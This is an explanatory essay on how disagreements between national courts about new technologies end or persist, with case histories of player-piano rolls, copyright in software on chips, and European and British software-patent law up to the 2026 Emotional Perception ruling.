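# When Courts in Different Countries Disagree About a New Technology: How the Splits End or Last

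## What a split between courts is, and the ways it can end

Judges in different countries often have to answer the same legal question about a new technology at about the same time, and they do not always agree. In a hypothetical case, a company sells glasses that read printed pages aloud to the wearer, which requires holding an image of each page in memory for a few seconds. A publisher sues in two countries. The court in country A rules that such a brief image is not legally a copy, so the glasses stay on sale. The court in country B rules that even a brief image is a copy and orders the company to stop selling the glasses.

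A split occurs when courts in two jurisdictions (territories with their own courts and law) give incompatible answers to the same legal question on closely similar facts. American lawyers use the word more narrowly. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) defines a "circuit split" as a disagreement among the 13 federal appeals courts on a question of federal law. Those courts all interpret the same statutes and sit under the same Supreme Court, while the courts in a split as defined here may share neither.

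### Why the court in B need not follow the court in A

Territoriality is the principle that a country's law governs acts done within its borders. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, bases it on state sovereignty in *Patent law*, which explains that each country may regulate and protect inventions by its own standards. The US government warns inventors in *Is My U.S. Patent Good in Other Countries?* that a US patent has no effect in a foreign country. So the court in A applies A's statute to glasses sold in A, and the judges in B are bound by B's legislature and higher courts.

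A judgment can take effect in another country only if the winner asks a court there to enforce it. Under HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), a Hague Conference on Private International Law treaty in force since September 2023, member states must enforce one another's civil judgments without re-examining the merits. But Article 2 excludes intellectual property and privacy, which account for most of the disputes in the sections that follow. The intellectual property exclusion came after much argument, according to *Conclusion of the HCCH Judgments Convention*. Enforcement would not end a split anyway, because it would oblige one company to pay one publisher without changing B's law.

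### What can link two courts

The strongest link is a common final court, whose reading of the law binds both of the courts that disagree. Such a court can end a split, but it may also decide to tolerate one. In the British Empire, the Privy Council in London heard final appeals from the colonies. *Just How Common is the Common Law?*, by Australia's then chief justice, Susan Kiefel (2019), traced its decline. Early in the twentieth century it was the highest court for a quarter of the world's population; a 2014 paper put the share at 0.1 per cent. The Privy Council had stopped insisting on uniformity well before appeals from Australia ended altogether in 1986. In 1967 it let stand an Australian ruling on defamation damages that departed from English law, because it saw no compelling need for uniformity in matters of domestic significance. British and Australian judges later disagreed about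 when a gang member is responsible for a killing by another member. By then no court stood above both, and the disagreement remained.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in Luxembourg is the common final court for EU law. It does not hear appeals from national courts. A national judge who is unsure what an EU rule means pauses the case and sends the CJEU a question, called a preliminary reference. The CJEU interprets the rule, and the national judge applies that interpretation to the facts. Courts elsewhere in the EU must then read the rule the same way.

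Lower courts may refer a question to the CJEU. Courts from which no appeal lies must do so, with three exceptions: the EU question is irrelevant to the case, the CJEU has already interpreted the provision, or the right reading is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt. The last exception leaves an opening for splits inside the EU, since two supreme courts can each find their own reading obvious. The CJEU narrowed that opening a little in *Case C-767/23 Remling* (2026). From 2020 to 2023, the highest Dutch administrative court had given summary reasons in 85 per cent of the 11,047 immigration cases it decided on the merits. The CJEU held that a last-instance court which declines to refer must explain specifically which exception applies and why, even if neither party asked for a reference.

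The procedure is slow and countries use it unevenly. *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, by the court's deputy registrar, Marc-André Gaudissart, reports 580 new references in 2025, plus 65 that the court passed to the EU's General Court. Italian courts sent 110 of the 580 and French courts 17. An answer took 16.9 months on average. Since 2024 the General Court has handled references in six fields, such as value added tax and compensation for delayed passengers, but references on copyright and data protection still go to the Court of Justice.

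A weaker link is a common text, meaning a treaty or statute that both courts are interpreting, whether or not they share a higher court. Treaties often include provisions on uniformity. Under Article 20 of the Hague convention, for example, courts must have regard to the convention's international character and to the need to apply it uniformly. No court enforces that instruction across borders, but a judge in B cannot explain a different result by pointing to different words.

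Without a shared text, a foreign ruling is at most persuasive authority, which a court may follow but need not. *The Significance of Comparative Law to Common Law Judges* (Kiefel, 2019) quotes Australian judges who said in 1986 that decisions from other common law countries were now "useful only to the degree of the persuasiveness of their reasoning". Foreign rulings can still have real influence, in Australia and elsewhere. The UK Supreme Court, for example, drew on an Australian judgment from the 1980s when it decided two recent negligence claims against the police. But Kiefel thought that Australian judges had limited scope to consult European law on intellectual property, especially patents, which may make such influence less likely in most of the disputes below. According to *Beyond Cherry-Picking* (2011), an article on constitutional courts, some countries decry the use of foreign law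 and others expressly authorise it.

Sometimes the only link between the two courts is trade. The maker of the glasses wants to sell in both countries and has to choose between one design that satisfies the stricter court and a separate design for each country, and neither court has a duty to make that choice easier.

### Real and apparent splits

Courts can reach opposite results without disagreeing about the law. If the evidence in B had shown that the glasses sent every page to the company's servers and kept it there for years, the publisher would have won in B and lost in A, but the two courts might still have agreed on every legal point. An apparent split is one in which the opposite outcomes come from different facts, evidence or claims. If the court in A would have ruled as the court in B did when given B's evidence and claims, the split is only apparent.

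Finding out whether courts really disagree means reading their judgments, because people who announce a conflict often have a reason to find one. The United States Supreme Court is more likely to take a case that involves a split, and *Resolving Circuit Splits* notes that petitioners therefore routinely allege conflicts. Companies lobbying for a new statute and journalists looking for a headline have similar motives.

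A split is real even when it comes from different statutes. If A's copyright act exempts temporary copies and B's does not, the two countries give different answers about the glasses. The source of the split matters mainly because it affects what could end it, since a judge in B can reconsider a precedent but cannot change the act.

Courts in different countries can converge in their rules or in their outcomes. Convergence of rules means that the legal tests become the same. Convergence of outcomes means that the parties get the same practical result although the tests still differ. *Globalizing Corporate Governance* (Gilson 2001) draws a similar distinction between convergence of form and convergence of function. If B goes on calling the brief image a copy but its courts award the publisher one euro and leave the glasses on sale, outcomes have converged although the rules still differ. The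 reverse also happens when two courts adopt the same test in the same words but apply it in opposite ways.

Comparative lawyers have long started by asking whether different rules do the same job. Michaels, in *The Functional Method of Comparative Law*, considers this a strong tool for understanding and comparing laws but a weak one for unifying them. That seems right for splits between courts too. A business may care only about outcomes, but rules that differ on paper can produce different outcomes in the next case.

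### Five endings

To classify a split, find the event after which the two answers stopped being incompatible, and ask who brought it about.

1. A higher court decides. It may stand above both countries, as the CJEU does within the EU, or only above the court in B, whose ruling it reverses on grounds of its own.
2. One court adopts the other's view. The evidence has to be in the judgment: the court in B discusses the reasoning from A and accepts it. Arriving at the same place by coincidence is not enough. If B's supreme court reverses because A's reasoning persuaded it, the case belongs here.
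3. Legislatures or a treaty settle it. The new text must answer the question that divided the courts, as when B's parliament amends its copyright act to permit copies that last a few seconds.
4. It is bypassed. A government, legislature or company changes the facts or the rules before a final court decides, and the question stops mattering without anyone having answered it. The company might redesign the glasses so that they store no image, or buy a licence from the publisher. A statute can count as a bypass too, if it removes the occasion for the dispute and leaves the disputed point alone.
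5. It lasts. The same party could still win in A and lose in B on the same facts. A split with appeals pending belongs here only provisionally.

American circuit splits give some idea of how often to expect each ending, though conditions there favour closure far more than conditions between countries do. Beim and Rader (2019), in *Legal Uniformity in American Courts*, collected splits that arose between 2005 and 2013. The Supreme Court resolved one third of them, all within three years of when they arose. The other two thirds kept producing litigation without fading, and they did not become more likely to be resolved over time. Courts did not often persuade each other, either. *Twelve sisters*, a study of 151 active splits in four areas of law, found little evidence that conflict helps judges learn.

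Congress does not often step in either. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of 65 statutes that overrode or codified an appeals court decision between 1990 and 1998, affecting a tiny share of the decisions. It also lists 97 splits that arose or deepened in 2025 and were still in place in July 2026.

So even when courts share one set of statutes, one supreme court and one legislature, the most common outcome is that the split lasts. We should expect even less resolution among courts that share none of the three. The comparison is loose, though, because 28 of the 97 splits concern criminal law and procedure and very few concern technology. In American appeals courts, the first panel's answer also binds later panels of the same court, which prolongs disagreements that a foreign supreme court would be free to revisit.

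### Patents, copyright and data protection

Most of the disputes that follow fall under one of three bodies of law. A patent lets the owner of an invention stop others from making, using or selling it, generally for 20 years from the filing date, in exchange for publishing how it works. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the main conditions: the invention must be new, not obvious to a skilled person in the field, capable of industrial use, and of a kind that the law accepts as patentable. No single patent covers the whole world. An inventor applies country by country, or through a regional office such as the European Patent Office, so the same invention can come before many offices and courts. Patents are a good place to look for splits because the facts barely change from one country to the next.

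Copyright protects expression, such as the text of a novel or the code of a program, but not the underlying ideas or methods. Like a patent, it is territorial, but it needs no application. WIPO's *IP and international markets* notes that copyright arises automatically in every state party to the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. One act of copying online can therefore lead to claims in many countries at once.

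Data protection law restricts what companies and public bodies may do with information about identifiable people, even if the information is not secret. It also gives those people rights, such as the right to see the data and have errors corrected, but it is not a form of property. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also limits the transfer of such data to other countries, so European courts regularly have to judge foreign law.

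### Which disputes get noticed

The following sections cover well-known disputes, which reached high courts, alarmed an industry or attracted scholars' attention. In a 2005 article on case selection, the political scientist Ran Hirschl complained that comparative constitutional law lacked a coherent methodology (abstract in *Hirschl on Case Selection in Comparative Constitutional Law*, 2006). The same complaint applies to technology disputes, since nobody has a full list of international splits to sample from. Even for the United States, *Legal Uniformity in American Courts* began by acknowledging that no one knew how many splits there were.

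A count of famous splits is biased in more than one direction. Lasting splits are probably over-represented, because a disagreement that goes on for thirty years attracts articles and conferences. Splits that ended in a statute or a treaty probably are too, because the lobbying made them famous. Quiet endings are missed, because when a court in B reads the ruling from A and agrees with it, nobody writes about either ruling. The count also leaves out technologies on which every court agreed from the start, so it cannot show how often a new technology divides courts. If six out of ten famous splits lasted, 60 per cent would be a poor estimate of the chance that the next split will last. Famous cases can still show that a given ending is possible and what steps led to it.

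## Player-piano rolls and computer code: copyright splits settled by legislation, 1886–1996

Courts in the 1880s had to decide whether punched card or paper for mechanical instruments was a copy of something a person had written, even though only a machine could use it. Courts in the 1980s faced the same question about computer chips. Both times, courts in different countries gave opposite answers, and legislatures and treaty negotiators ended the split.

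### How a paper roll plays a tune

A player piano ran on air pressure. A strip of paper passed over a row of ducts and kept them sealed. When a hole in the paper reached a duct, air entered and set off a device that sounded one note. The most direct way to make a roll was to mark each note of the printed score on a sheet of paper as a hole of the right size and position, then cut the holes. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), manufacturers also copied each other's rolls or recorded a pianist at a special piano. American factories made between 1 million and 1.5 million rolls in 1902.

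Everyone agreed that a roll maker who used the score had taken the composer's notes. But copyright statutes referred to copies, and publishers and manufacturers disagreed about whether a roll was one. Publishers considered it an edition of the music for machines, just as the printed sheet was an edition for pianists. Manufacturers considered it part of an instrument, like the pinned cylinder in a music box.

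The manufacturers also thought a treaty protected them. Switzerland was the centre of the music-box industry, and most of the composers whose tunes it used were foreign. According to an 1895 account in Le Droit d'Auteur, the journal of the Berne Convention's international office, the Swiss asked for protection from prosecution in France during trade talks in the 1860s, and France passed a law in 1866 that exempted mechanical instruments. The countries that signed the Berne Convention in 1886 added a similar clause in a closing protocol, under which making and selling instruments that mechanically reproduced copyright tunes was not infringement.

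The Berne negotiators were probably thinking of music boxes, which played, poorly, only the few tunes on their cylinders. Within a few years factories were selling instruments with interchangeable discs and cards, so a customer could keep buying new tunes. One German factory's 1889 prospectus listed 3,000 pieces. The composer Waldmann, whose music the factory had used, gave the court in Leipzig a declaration by 600 singers that they had dropped his songs because the machines had made them too familiar. The Berne clause mentioned only "instruments", which left open whether a disc sold on its own was an instrument.

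### The courts divide

The split began in 1888. In January a federal court in Massachusetts ruled, in *Kennedy v. McTammany*, that a punched strip for a small mechanical organ did not infringe copyright, because it was part of a machine and nobody was meant to read it. In December Germany's highest court, the Imperial Court, ruled that cardboard discs did infringe, because a disc sold separately did the same job as printed music, and a professional musician could even decipher one and play the tune on another instrument. The court read the Berne clause as covering only instruments whose mechanism and tune were inseparable. Lower courts in Leipzig and Gera kept citing the clause in the manufacturers' favour, and the Imperial Court repeated its view twice in 1891.

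The English Court of Appeal sided with the manufacturers in *Boosey v. Whight* (1899), in which a music publisher sued over rolls for the Aeolian, a mechanical organ. Lindley, giving judgment, accepted that the rolls came from the publisher's sheets and that copying a sheet by "some other method not yet invented" would infringe. But he thought playing from a page that a person reads was different from playing with a roll that forms part of the mechanism. The trial judge had stopped the defendants only from printing the publisher's performance directions on the rolls, and the Court of Appeal allowed that too.

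The United States Supreme Court reached the same result in February 1908. White-Smith published two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", and Apollo sold rolls of them. The court adopted an expert witness's definition of a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". According to most of the testimony, even people who made rolls could not read them as music. The court left any hardship to composers for Congress to address.

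The German and American courts disagreed at least partly about law, so the split was not merely apparent, although they also took different views of the facts. The German judges believed that a musician could read a disc, while the American judges did not believe that one could read a roll. Charles Cronin, who calls the reasoning in the English and American cases tortured, notes that the claim that humans cannot read rolls is "not quite true". Better evidence might not have changed much, though, because the American court also relied on the fact that nobody intended the rolls to be read like sheet music, and the German court cared about the function a disc served.

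The U.S. Supreme Court said that all the earlier decisions counsel had brought to its attention went against the composers. It quoted *Boosey* at length as persuasive authority but quoted none of the German or Italian judgments. Apollo's lawyers had been more careful, claiming only the support of every court "of England and America". The court also used the Berne clause, although the United States had not joined the convention. It doubted that Congress had meant to give foreign composers more protection in America than American composers could get abroad.

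Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed with the result because of the weight of existing opinion, but disliked it. He reasoned that a composer creates an arrangement of sounds, so on principle anything that mechanically reproduces the arrangement "ought to be held a copy". If the statute was too narrow, he thought Congress should widen it unless some other policy weighed against doing so.

By September 1908, when Le Droit d'Auteur (1908) surveyed the field, the main rulings looked like this:

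| Country | Court and date | Who won | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Imperial Court, 1888 and 1891 | Composers | A disc sold separately does the job of sheet music |
| England | Court of Appeal, 1899 | Manufacturers | A roll is part of a machine |
| Italy | Courts in Florence, Milan and Bologna, 1905–1907 | Composers | The 1882 statute covers reproduction by any method |
| Belgium | Court of Cassation, 1907 | Manufacturers | The Berne clause covers all mechanical instruments |
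| United States | Supreme Court, February 1908 | Manufacturers | People must be able to read a copy |
| Austria | Supreme Court, May 1908 | Manufacturers | An 1895 statute exempts mechanical instruments |
| France | Court of Cassation, July 1908 | Manufacturers for tunes, authors for sung words | The 1866 law exempts only "airs" |

Courts in Belgium and Italy both had to interpret the Berne clause. In Brussels, the composers Massenet and Puccini sued a phonograph company under a Belgian statute that was more generous to them than the convention. Belgium's highest court held that the clause overrode the statute and also covered recordings of singing. Italian courts read the clause as the German Imperial Court had, and found for the composers. Without a shared final court, the shared text did not keep the two countries' rulings consistent, and in Belgium it left composers worse off than the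 statute alone would have.

The Talking Machine World (1908), an American trade paper on the winning side, stressed that the supreme courts of Austria, Belgium and the United States had each independently ruled for the record makers. The courts agreed at most on the outcome. One had applied an express exemption, another a treaty clause and the third a definition of "copy", so amending any one of those texts could have ended the agreement.

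Germany had meanwhile departed from its Imperial Court's position with a 1901 statute that let manufacturers use copyright music on interchangeable parts, unless the instrument could match the expression of a live performer. The exception applied to imported American pianolas but not to the instruments made in Leipzig. The Reichstag also asked the government to negotiate a treaty against all unauthorised mechanical reproduction. German legislators were apparently willing to make their manufacturers pay composers if foreign competitors had to pay too.

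### Berlin, Washington and London replace the rulings

The Berne countries met in Berlin that autumn. Article 13 of the *Revised Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* (1908) gave composers the exclusive right to authorise the adaptation of their music to mechanical instruments. It also let each country attach conditions that applied only within its borders. Music that a manufacturer had already lawfully adapted in a country stayed free there, but customs officers elsewhere could seize copies imported without permission. Every member had to consent to a revision, and Switzerland had successfully defended the music-box clause at the previous conference, in 1896, so the freedom to attach conditions probably made agreement easier.

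In Washington the fight was more about who would control the rolls than about whether composers should be paid. According to a study by the law professor Harry Henn in the Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960), the Aeolian Company had signed exclusive long-term licences with many publishers and in return paid to take White-Smith's case to the Supreme Court. If the publishers had won, Aeolian might have controlled the market for popular rolls. A lawyer for rival manufacturers told Congress that these companies did not object to paying composers if every manufacturer could use the music.

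The House Committee on Patents had first meant to give composers an unrestricted right, according to *The House Report 1 on the Copyright Act of 1909* (1909). It changed its mind when the hearings pointed to a "mechanical-music trust", and noted that one company had contracts with more than 80 leading publishers. Congress's solution, in the *1909 Copyright Act* (1909), was a compulsory licence, which lets anyone use a work for a set fee without the owner's consent. A composer could keep a song off rolls and records, but once the composer had allowed one manufacturer to use it, any other could do so for two cents per roll or record. The Act covered only music published after it took effect in July 1909, and a federal appeals court was still applying *White-Smith* to an older song in 1915.

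Britain followed in 1911. A parliamentary committee added a compulsory licence to the government's bill, which *A New Era and New Legislation* calls a "nasty surprise" for those who had expected the bill to pass smoothly. The Act, as published in the Irish Statute Book, set the royalty at 2.5 per cent of the retail price for the first two years and 5 per cent after that, with a minimum of a halfpenny per work.

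The split lasted just under 20 years, measured from the German ruling of December 1888 to the signing of the Berlin text in November 1908, or about 23 and a half years if measured to July 1912, when the British Act took effect. National laws came to recognize the composer's right but still differed on the price and the conditions.

### The same question on a chip

Programmers write source code in a language that people can read. Another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor carries out. In the early 1980s manufacturers often stored object code permanently in read-only memory (ROM) chips, and a rival could copy a chip's contents without seeing the source code.

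As Henn pointed out, the 1909 Act changed the result of *White-Smith* but not its rationale, so American judges still had a precedent that a copy was something people could read. In 1979 a federal judge in Illinois relied on that precedent in *Data Cash v. JS&A*, a case about a chess computer, and held that a ROM was not a copy of the program. An appeals court upheld the result on a different ground. By then Congress had rewritten the statute. The Copyright Act of 1976 requires only that someone can perceive the work "with the aid of a machine or device", and a 1980 amendment defined computer programs.

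Apple then sued makers of compatible computers in several countries. The American, Australian and Canadian cases all involved the programs Applesoft and Autostart ROM, so their facts were unusually similar for cases in different countries.

In *Apple v. Franklin*, Franklin admitted copying Apple's operating system programs but argued that copyright did not cover them. A US federal appeals court rejected that argument in August 1983, holding that a program in object code is a literary work, that a ROM chip containing a program can be a copy of it, and that the statute makes no exception for operating systems. The judges relied mainly on the wording of the 1976 Copyright Act and its 1980 amendments.

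In December 1983 an Australian trial judge ruled for the importer of a clone named the Wombat, in the case that became *Computer Edge v. Apple*. The judge held that a literary work had to inform, instruct or entertain a human reader. An appeal court reversed that ruling in May 1984, but the High Court of Australia restored the importer's victory in 1986 by three votes to two. The majority accepted that source code was a literary work. But its reasoning about the chip closely resembled *Boosey*, as it found that the electrical charges were not writing that anyone could see or was meant to read, nor a reproduction or translation of the source code.

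Canada's Supreme Court ruled for Apple in *Apple v. Mackintosh* (1990). The Canadian statute gave authors the right to reproduce a work "in any material form whatever", and the court held that a chip was such a form. Australia's statute also referred to reproduction in a material form. Both countries had inherited much of their copyright law from the British Act of 1911, so different wording only partly explains why the two courts disagreed.

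In the *Inkasso-Programm* case of May 1985, which concerned debt-collection software, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that copyright could protect computer programs. But it considered a program original enough only if creating it took clearly more than the skill of an average programmer. An ordinary program that an American court would protect could therefore go unprotected in Germany, however readable its code was.

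### Statutes first, treaties later

Legislatures acted before the last appeals were decided. Australia's parliament amended its Copyright Act in June 1984, about six months after the trial ruling, to cover programs in object code. The High Court's 1986 decision in *Computer Edge* therefore interpreted the old text. Germany, France, Britain and Japan passed software amendments in 1985, and Canada did so in 1988. Japan's trade ministry had wanted a separate statute with a shorter term and compulsory licences, but dropped the plan under American pressure.

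The German amendment listed programs among protected works but did not change the originality threshold. The European Economic Community's software directive of 1991 removed that threshold by requiring member states to protect any program that was its author's "own intellectual creation" and to apply no other test. Germany added this rule to its statute in June 1993, eight years after *Inkasso-Programm*.

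TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, set the worldwide rule in 1994. Article 10 requires members to protect computer programs, "whether in source or object code", as literary works under the Berne Convention. The WIPO Copyright Treaty of December 1996 repeated the rule in slightly different words.

For software companies, the split was mostly over before the treaties were signed. Between the United States and Australia, it lasted about six months for new copying, and most other industrial countries had settled the point by 1988. TRIPS was signed ten years and four months after the Australian trial ruling, and the 1996 treaty came 13 years after the ruling, but both mainly extended a rule that those countries had already adopted.

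### What made legislation possible

Judges could have ended the first split themselves, but a reversal would have been more disruptive the longer they waited. A text in The Talking Machine World (1910) noted that *Boosey* had stood undisturbed for ten years while the manufacture of instruments and records grew enormously. Overruling it would have made an entire industry infringers, whereas a legislature could leave the old rolls alone and require payment only for new ones.

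Both sides were also organised enough to bargain. Publishers and composers had been passing resolutions at international congresses for years, and the American manufacturers had more than $100 million of capital, according to the journal. A fee per roll made compromises easy to propose, since anyone who disliked two cents could suggest one cent, or a tenth of the retail price, as two bills before Congress did.

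Software fits this account less well. No country in the Apple cases settled the matter with a royalty, and the clone makers had far less political influence than the piano industry. Large companies did oppose each other over the 1991 directive, but the compromise divided permissions rather than money. IBM, Apple and Microsoft wanted tight control of their code, while Bull, Olivetti and Fujitsu wanted to study rivals' programs to build compatible products. The directive protected the code but allowed decompilation (translating object code back into a readable form) when a company needs it for compatibility. A divisible payment can therefore help produce a deal, but apparently is not necessary. It would be harder to use for AI training, where nobody counts copies the way a factory counts rolls.

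Having an existing forum for negotiation seems to have mattered in both cases, though it did not guarantee a settlement. The Berne countries met in 1896, eight years into the first split, and left the music-box clause in place. Trade talks helped settle the software split because a government that cared little about object code could accept Article 10 in return for better market access for its textiles or farm goods. The bargain covered less about patents, and countries that agreed on copyright in code continued to disagree about whether anyone could patent what the code did.

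## Software patents: Europe, the United States and Australia, 1972–2026

Copyright in code stops a rival from copying a program, but not from writing different code that does the same job. A patent can stop both, so software companies applied for patents too. From 1972, high courts had to decide whether a program could count as an invention.

Their tests are easier to compare when applied to the same claim, which is the sentence in a patent that defines what other people may not make, sell or do. Suppose a company claims an ordinary server connected to customers' phones. The server records which songs each listener plays to the end. It uses a formula to find the ten listeners whose histories most resemble a customer's, then sends the customer a song that most of those ten finished and the customer has never played. Assume that the formula is new, that no programmer would have thought of it,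 and that customers prefer its choices to those of every rival service. Everything new or clever about the invention is then in how it chooses songs, not in the machine.

### One treaty, two readings

The European Patent Convention of 1973 set up the European Patent Office (EPO) in Munich, which examines a single application and grants patents for as many member countries as the applicant chooses. The convention is not an EU treaty, and Britain stayed in it after leaving the EU. A company that wants protection in Britain can apply to the EPO or to the UK Intellectual Property Office (UKIPO), and British courts can revoke a patent from either. Appeals from EPO examiners go to the office's Boards of Appeal, and an Enlarged Board sits above those. No court has authority over both the Enlarged Board and the British courts.

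Article 52 of the convention lists things that are not inventions, including mathematical methods, ways of doing business and programs for computers, but it excludes them only "as such". The convention does not define "as such" or "invention". Britain's Patents Act 1977 has an almost identical list.

The EPO's boards began by looking for a technical contribution. In *Vicom* (1986), the board accepted a faster method of processing digital images, even though the method was mathematical, because it worked on signals that represented a physical object. In *IBM* (1998), a board accepted that even a program on a disk could be patented if running it had a "further technical effect" beyond the electrical activity that any program causes. A program that makes a computer use less memory has such an effect, but the song server does not, because it only improves recommendations.

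*Comvik* (2002) shifted the difficult question from whether a claim is an invention to whether it is obvious. The patent covered a mobile phone card with two identities, so that an employee could charge private and business calls to different accounts. The board held that a claim combining technical and non-technical features is an invention if it has technical character as a whole, but that only the features contributing to that character count in deciding whether it is obvious. It also let examiners include a non-technical aim in the problem they imagine giving to an engineer. The board treated splitting the phone bill as such an aim, and found that the two identities would have been obvious to an engineer asked to split it.

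In *Hitachi* (2004), a case about an automated auction, the board confirmed that using any technical means, even pen and paper, was enough to qualify as an invention. It then rejected the auction for lack of an inventive step. The song server would fail for the same reason. Its processor makes it an invention, but the imaginary engineer receives the formula along with the request to program it, and programming it is routine. The company would get no patent, however brilliant the formula is.

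In October 2006 the English Court of Appeal chose a different route in *Aerotel*. It decided two cases together, one about a system for prepaid telephone calls and the other about software that prepared the documents for setting up a company. NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026) sets out the four steps that the court required:

1. Construe the claim, which means working out what it covers.
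2. Identify what the inventor has actually contributed.
3. Ask whether that contribution falls solely within the excluded matter.
4. If it does not, check whether the contribution is technical.

The telephone system passed and the company-formation software failed. The song server fails at the third step because its contribution is a computer program for choosing songs, so the examiner does not consider whether the formula was obvious.

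The two approaches differed on the meaning of "invention". To identify a contribution, an English examiner had to compare the claim with what was already known, and so had to consider novelty before deciding whether there was an invention. In *Duns*, a case about estimating sales, an EPO board replied within weeks that this approach was "not consistent with a good-faith interpretation of the European Patent Convention". The board treated invention, novelty, inventive step and industrial use as separate requirements.

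### Why nobody settled it before 2026

In 2002 the European Commission proposed a directive on computer-implemented inventions that broadly followed the EPO's practice. The directive would have been EU law, so national judges could have sent the CJEU questions about it. Free-software campaigners feared it would entrench software patents, and large companies came to fear the amendments that the European Parliament might add. Parliament rejected the directive in July 2005 by 648 votes to 14, which left Europe's national courts without a common final court on software patents.

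The Court of Appeal regarded *Aerotel* as provisional. It thought the European case law was unsettled, and according to Corcoran (2026), in *UK Assessment of Computer Implemented Inventions moves closer to EPO Practice*, it warned that Britain might have to reconsider once the Enlarged Board had decided the question. It also proposed questions for the board. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, declined to hear an appeal in the company-formation case.

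*Symbian* (2008) eased the conflict between the British courts and the EPO. The program made a computer run more reliably by changing how it found shared pieces of code. The EPO had allowed the European application, and the Court of Appeal allowed the British one on the ground that a program that makes the computer itself work better makes a technical contribution. The judges continued to follow *Aerotel* but thought that most British and European decisions could be reconciled.

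Later that year the EPO's president referred the issue to the Enlarged Board in case G 3/08. The Enlarged Board may answer a president's question only if two of the EPO's own boards have given conflicting decisions. In 2010 it found that the case law had developed without conflicting, and declared the referral inadmissible. It could not use this procedure to resolve the split that mattered most in Britain, between the EPO's boards and the English Court of Appeal.

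In G 1/19 (2021), a case about software that simulated pedestrians moving through a building, the Enlarged Board finally approved the *Comvik* approach and the principles in *Duns*. After that, British judges could no longer call the European position unsettled. But the Court of Appeal generally has to follow its own precedents, so a change in British law still needed an applicant willing to go to the Supreme Court.

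### *Emotional Perception*

The change came on 11 February 2026, when the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents*. The invention resembled the song server. It recommended music, video or text likely to produce the same emotional response as a file the user already liked. It used an artificial neural network, a model trained by repeatedly adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs come close to target outputs. The network learned to connect what people perceive in a track with properties that a machine can measure.

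According to Mondaq's *Emotional Perception*, the company Mashtraxx filed the application in April 2019, and the application later passed to Emotional Perception AI. The UKIPO refused it in 2022, the High Court sided with the applicant in 2023, and the Court of Appeal restored the refusal in 2024. All three applied the *Aerotel* test but did not all reach the same result.

The Supreme Court gave two main reasons for dropping *Aerotel*. First, British courts should follow the Enlarged Board's decisions, though these are not strictly binding, unless they are convinced that the board is wrong or "beyond the ambit of reasonable difference of opinion". Second, the court found the board's reading of the treaty better, because Article 52(2) concerns only whether something is an invention, and *Aerotel* had mixed in questions of novelty and inventive step that belong to other articles. UKIPO warned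 that a change risked major disruption, but the Law Gazette reported that the judges said this approached the problem "from the wrong end of the telescope".

The applicant had also argued that a neural network was not a computer program, since nobody writes it as a sequence of logical commands and it can run on hardware without a central processor. The court rejected that argument. It defined a program as a set of instructions that any kind of computer can follow to manipulate data, and it counted the network's weights among those instructions, even though training had produced them. Building the network into a dedicated chip made no difference. If it had, an applicant could have avoided the exclusion by choosing different hardware.

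The claims contained a program but also mentioned a database, a communications network and a user device. Under the "any hardware" approach, which the court adopted from the EPO, that was enough to make the subject matter an invention. The song server meets this test just as easily.

The next stage, the "intermediate step", is harder for applicants. An examiner removes every feature that does not contribute to the technical character of the invention viewed as a whole, and only the remaining features count towards an inventive step. Lewis Silkin's *Supreme Court reboots UK approach to AI patents* (2026) stresses that this differs from the last step of *Aerotel*, in which examiners asked whether the contribution as a whole was technical. The examiner now assesses each feature, and one that would be non-technical on its own can stay if it interacts with the technical part.

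In the song server, the formula affects only which title appears on the phone, so it would probably be excluded, leaving a server, a memory, a network and a phone. There would be a stronger case for keeping it if it also identified listening histories that the server could delete without changing any recommendation, halving the memory the server needed.

The Supreme Court adopted only part of the EPO's approach. To assess inventive step, EPO examiners use the problem-and-solution method. They find the closest earlier technology, state the technical problem that the invention solves, and ask whether a skilled person would have found that solution obvious. British examiners use a test from *Pozzoli*, a 2007 case. They identify the skilled person and that person's general knowledge, identify the inventive concept and how it differs from what was known, and ask whether those differences were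 obvious. The court kept the *Pozzoli* test and adopted six of the seven *Duns* principles, leaving out the last, which concerns how to formulate the technical problem. It also left out the part of *Comvik* that lets an examiner build a non-technical aim into the problem.

The court also did not apply the intermediate step to the application. The parties had argued the case in the lower courts on the basis of *Aerotel*, and the judges did not want to create binding precedent without hearing from UKIPO and the specialist patent judges, so they sent the application back to UKIPO.

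### What examiners have done with the ruling

D Young & Co's *Navigating the post-Aerotel landscape* describes a report of 27 March 2026 in which the UKIPO examiner applied the new step in two ways. In one, the examiner filtered the claim and then compared what remained with an earlier Apple application. In the other, the examiner identified the claim's differences from the Apple application and then filtered those, much as the EPO does. The examiner found no inventive step either way.

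A further report on 28 May reached the same conclusion. GJE's *Emotional Perception* reproduces what remained of the claim: a processor, a memory that can store a database, a network, and a device on which a user can open files. The examiner had decided that a recommendation people find more useful is not a technical achievement, and that running a neural network on a computer has no "further technical effect", a phrase that comes from *IBM*.

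In July 2026 the UKIPO issued general instructions to examiners, *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977*. Examiners may now object to a claim as excluded matter only if it involves no technical means. They must go through the claim feature by feature and then apply *Pozzoli*. The EPO's guidelines do not bind them, although the notice recommends one chapter. Marks & Clerk's *Rewriting the rules* objects that the notice contains no British examples, which leaves it unclear how examiners will recognise technical character. It also notes that examiners often used to skip the search for earlier inventions when a software claim looked excluded. That will be harder to justify now that the result depends on inventive step.

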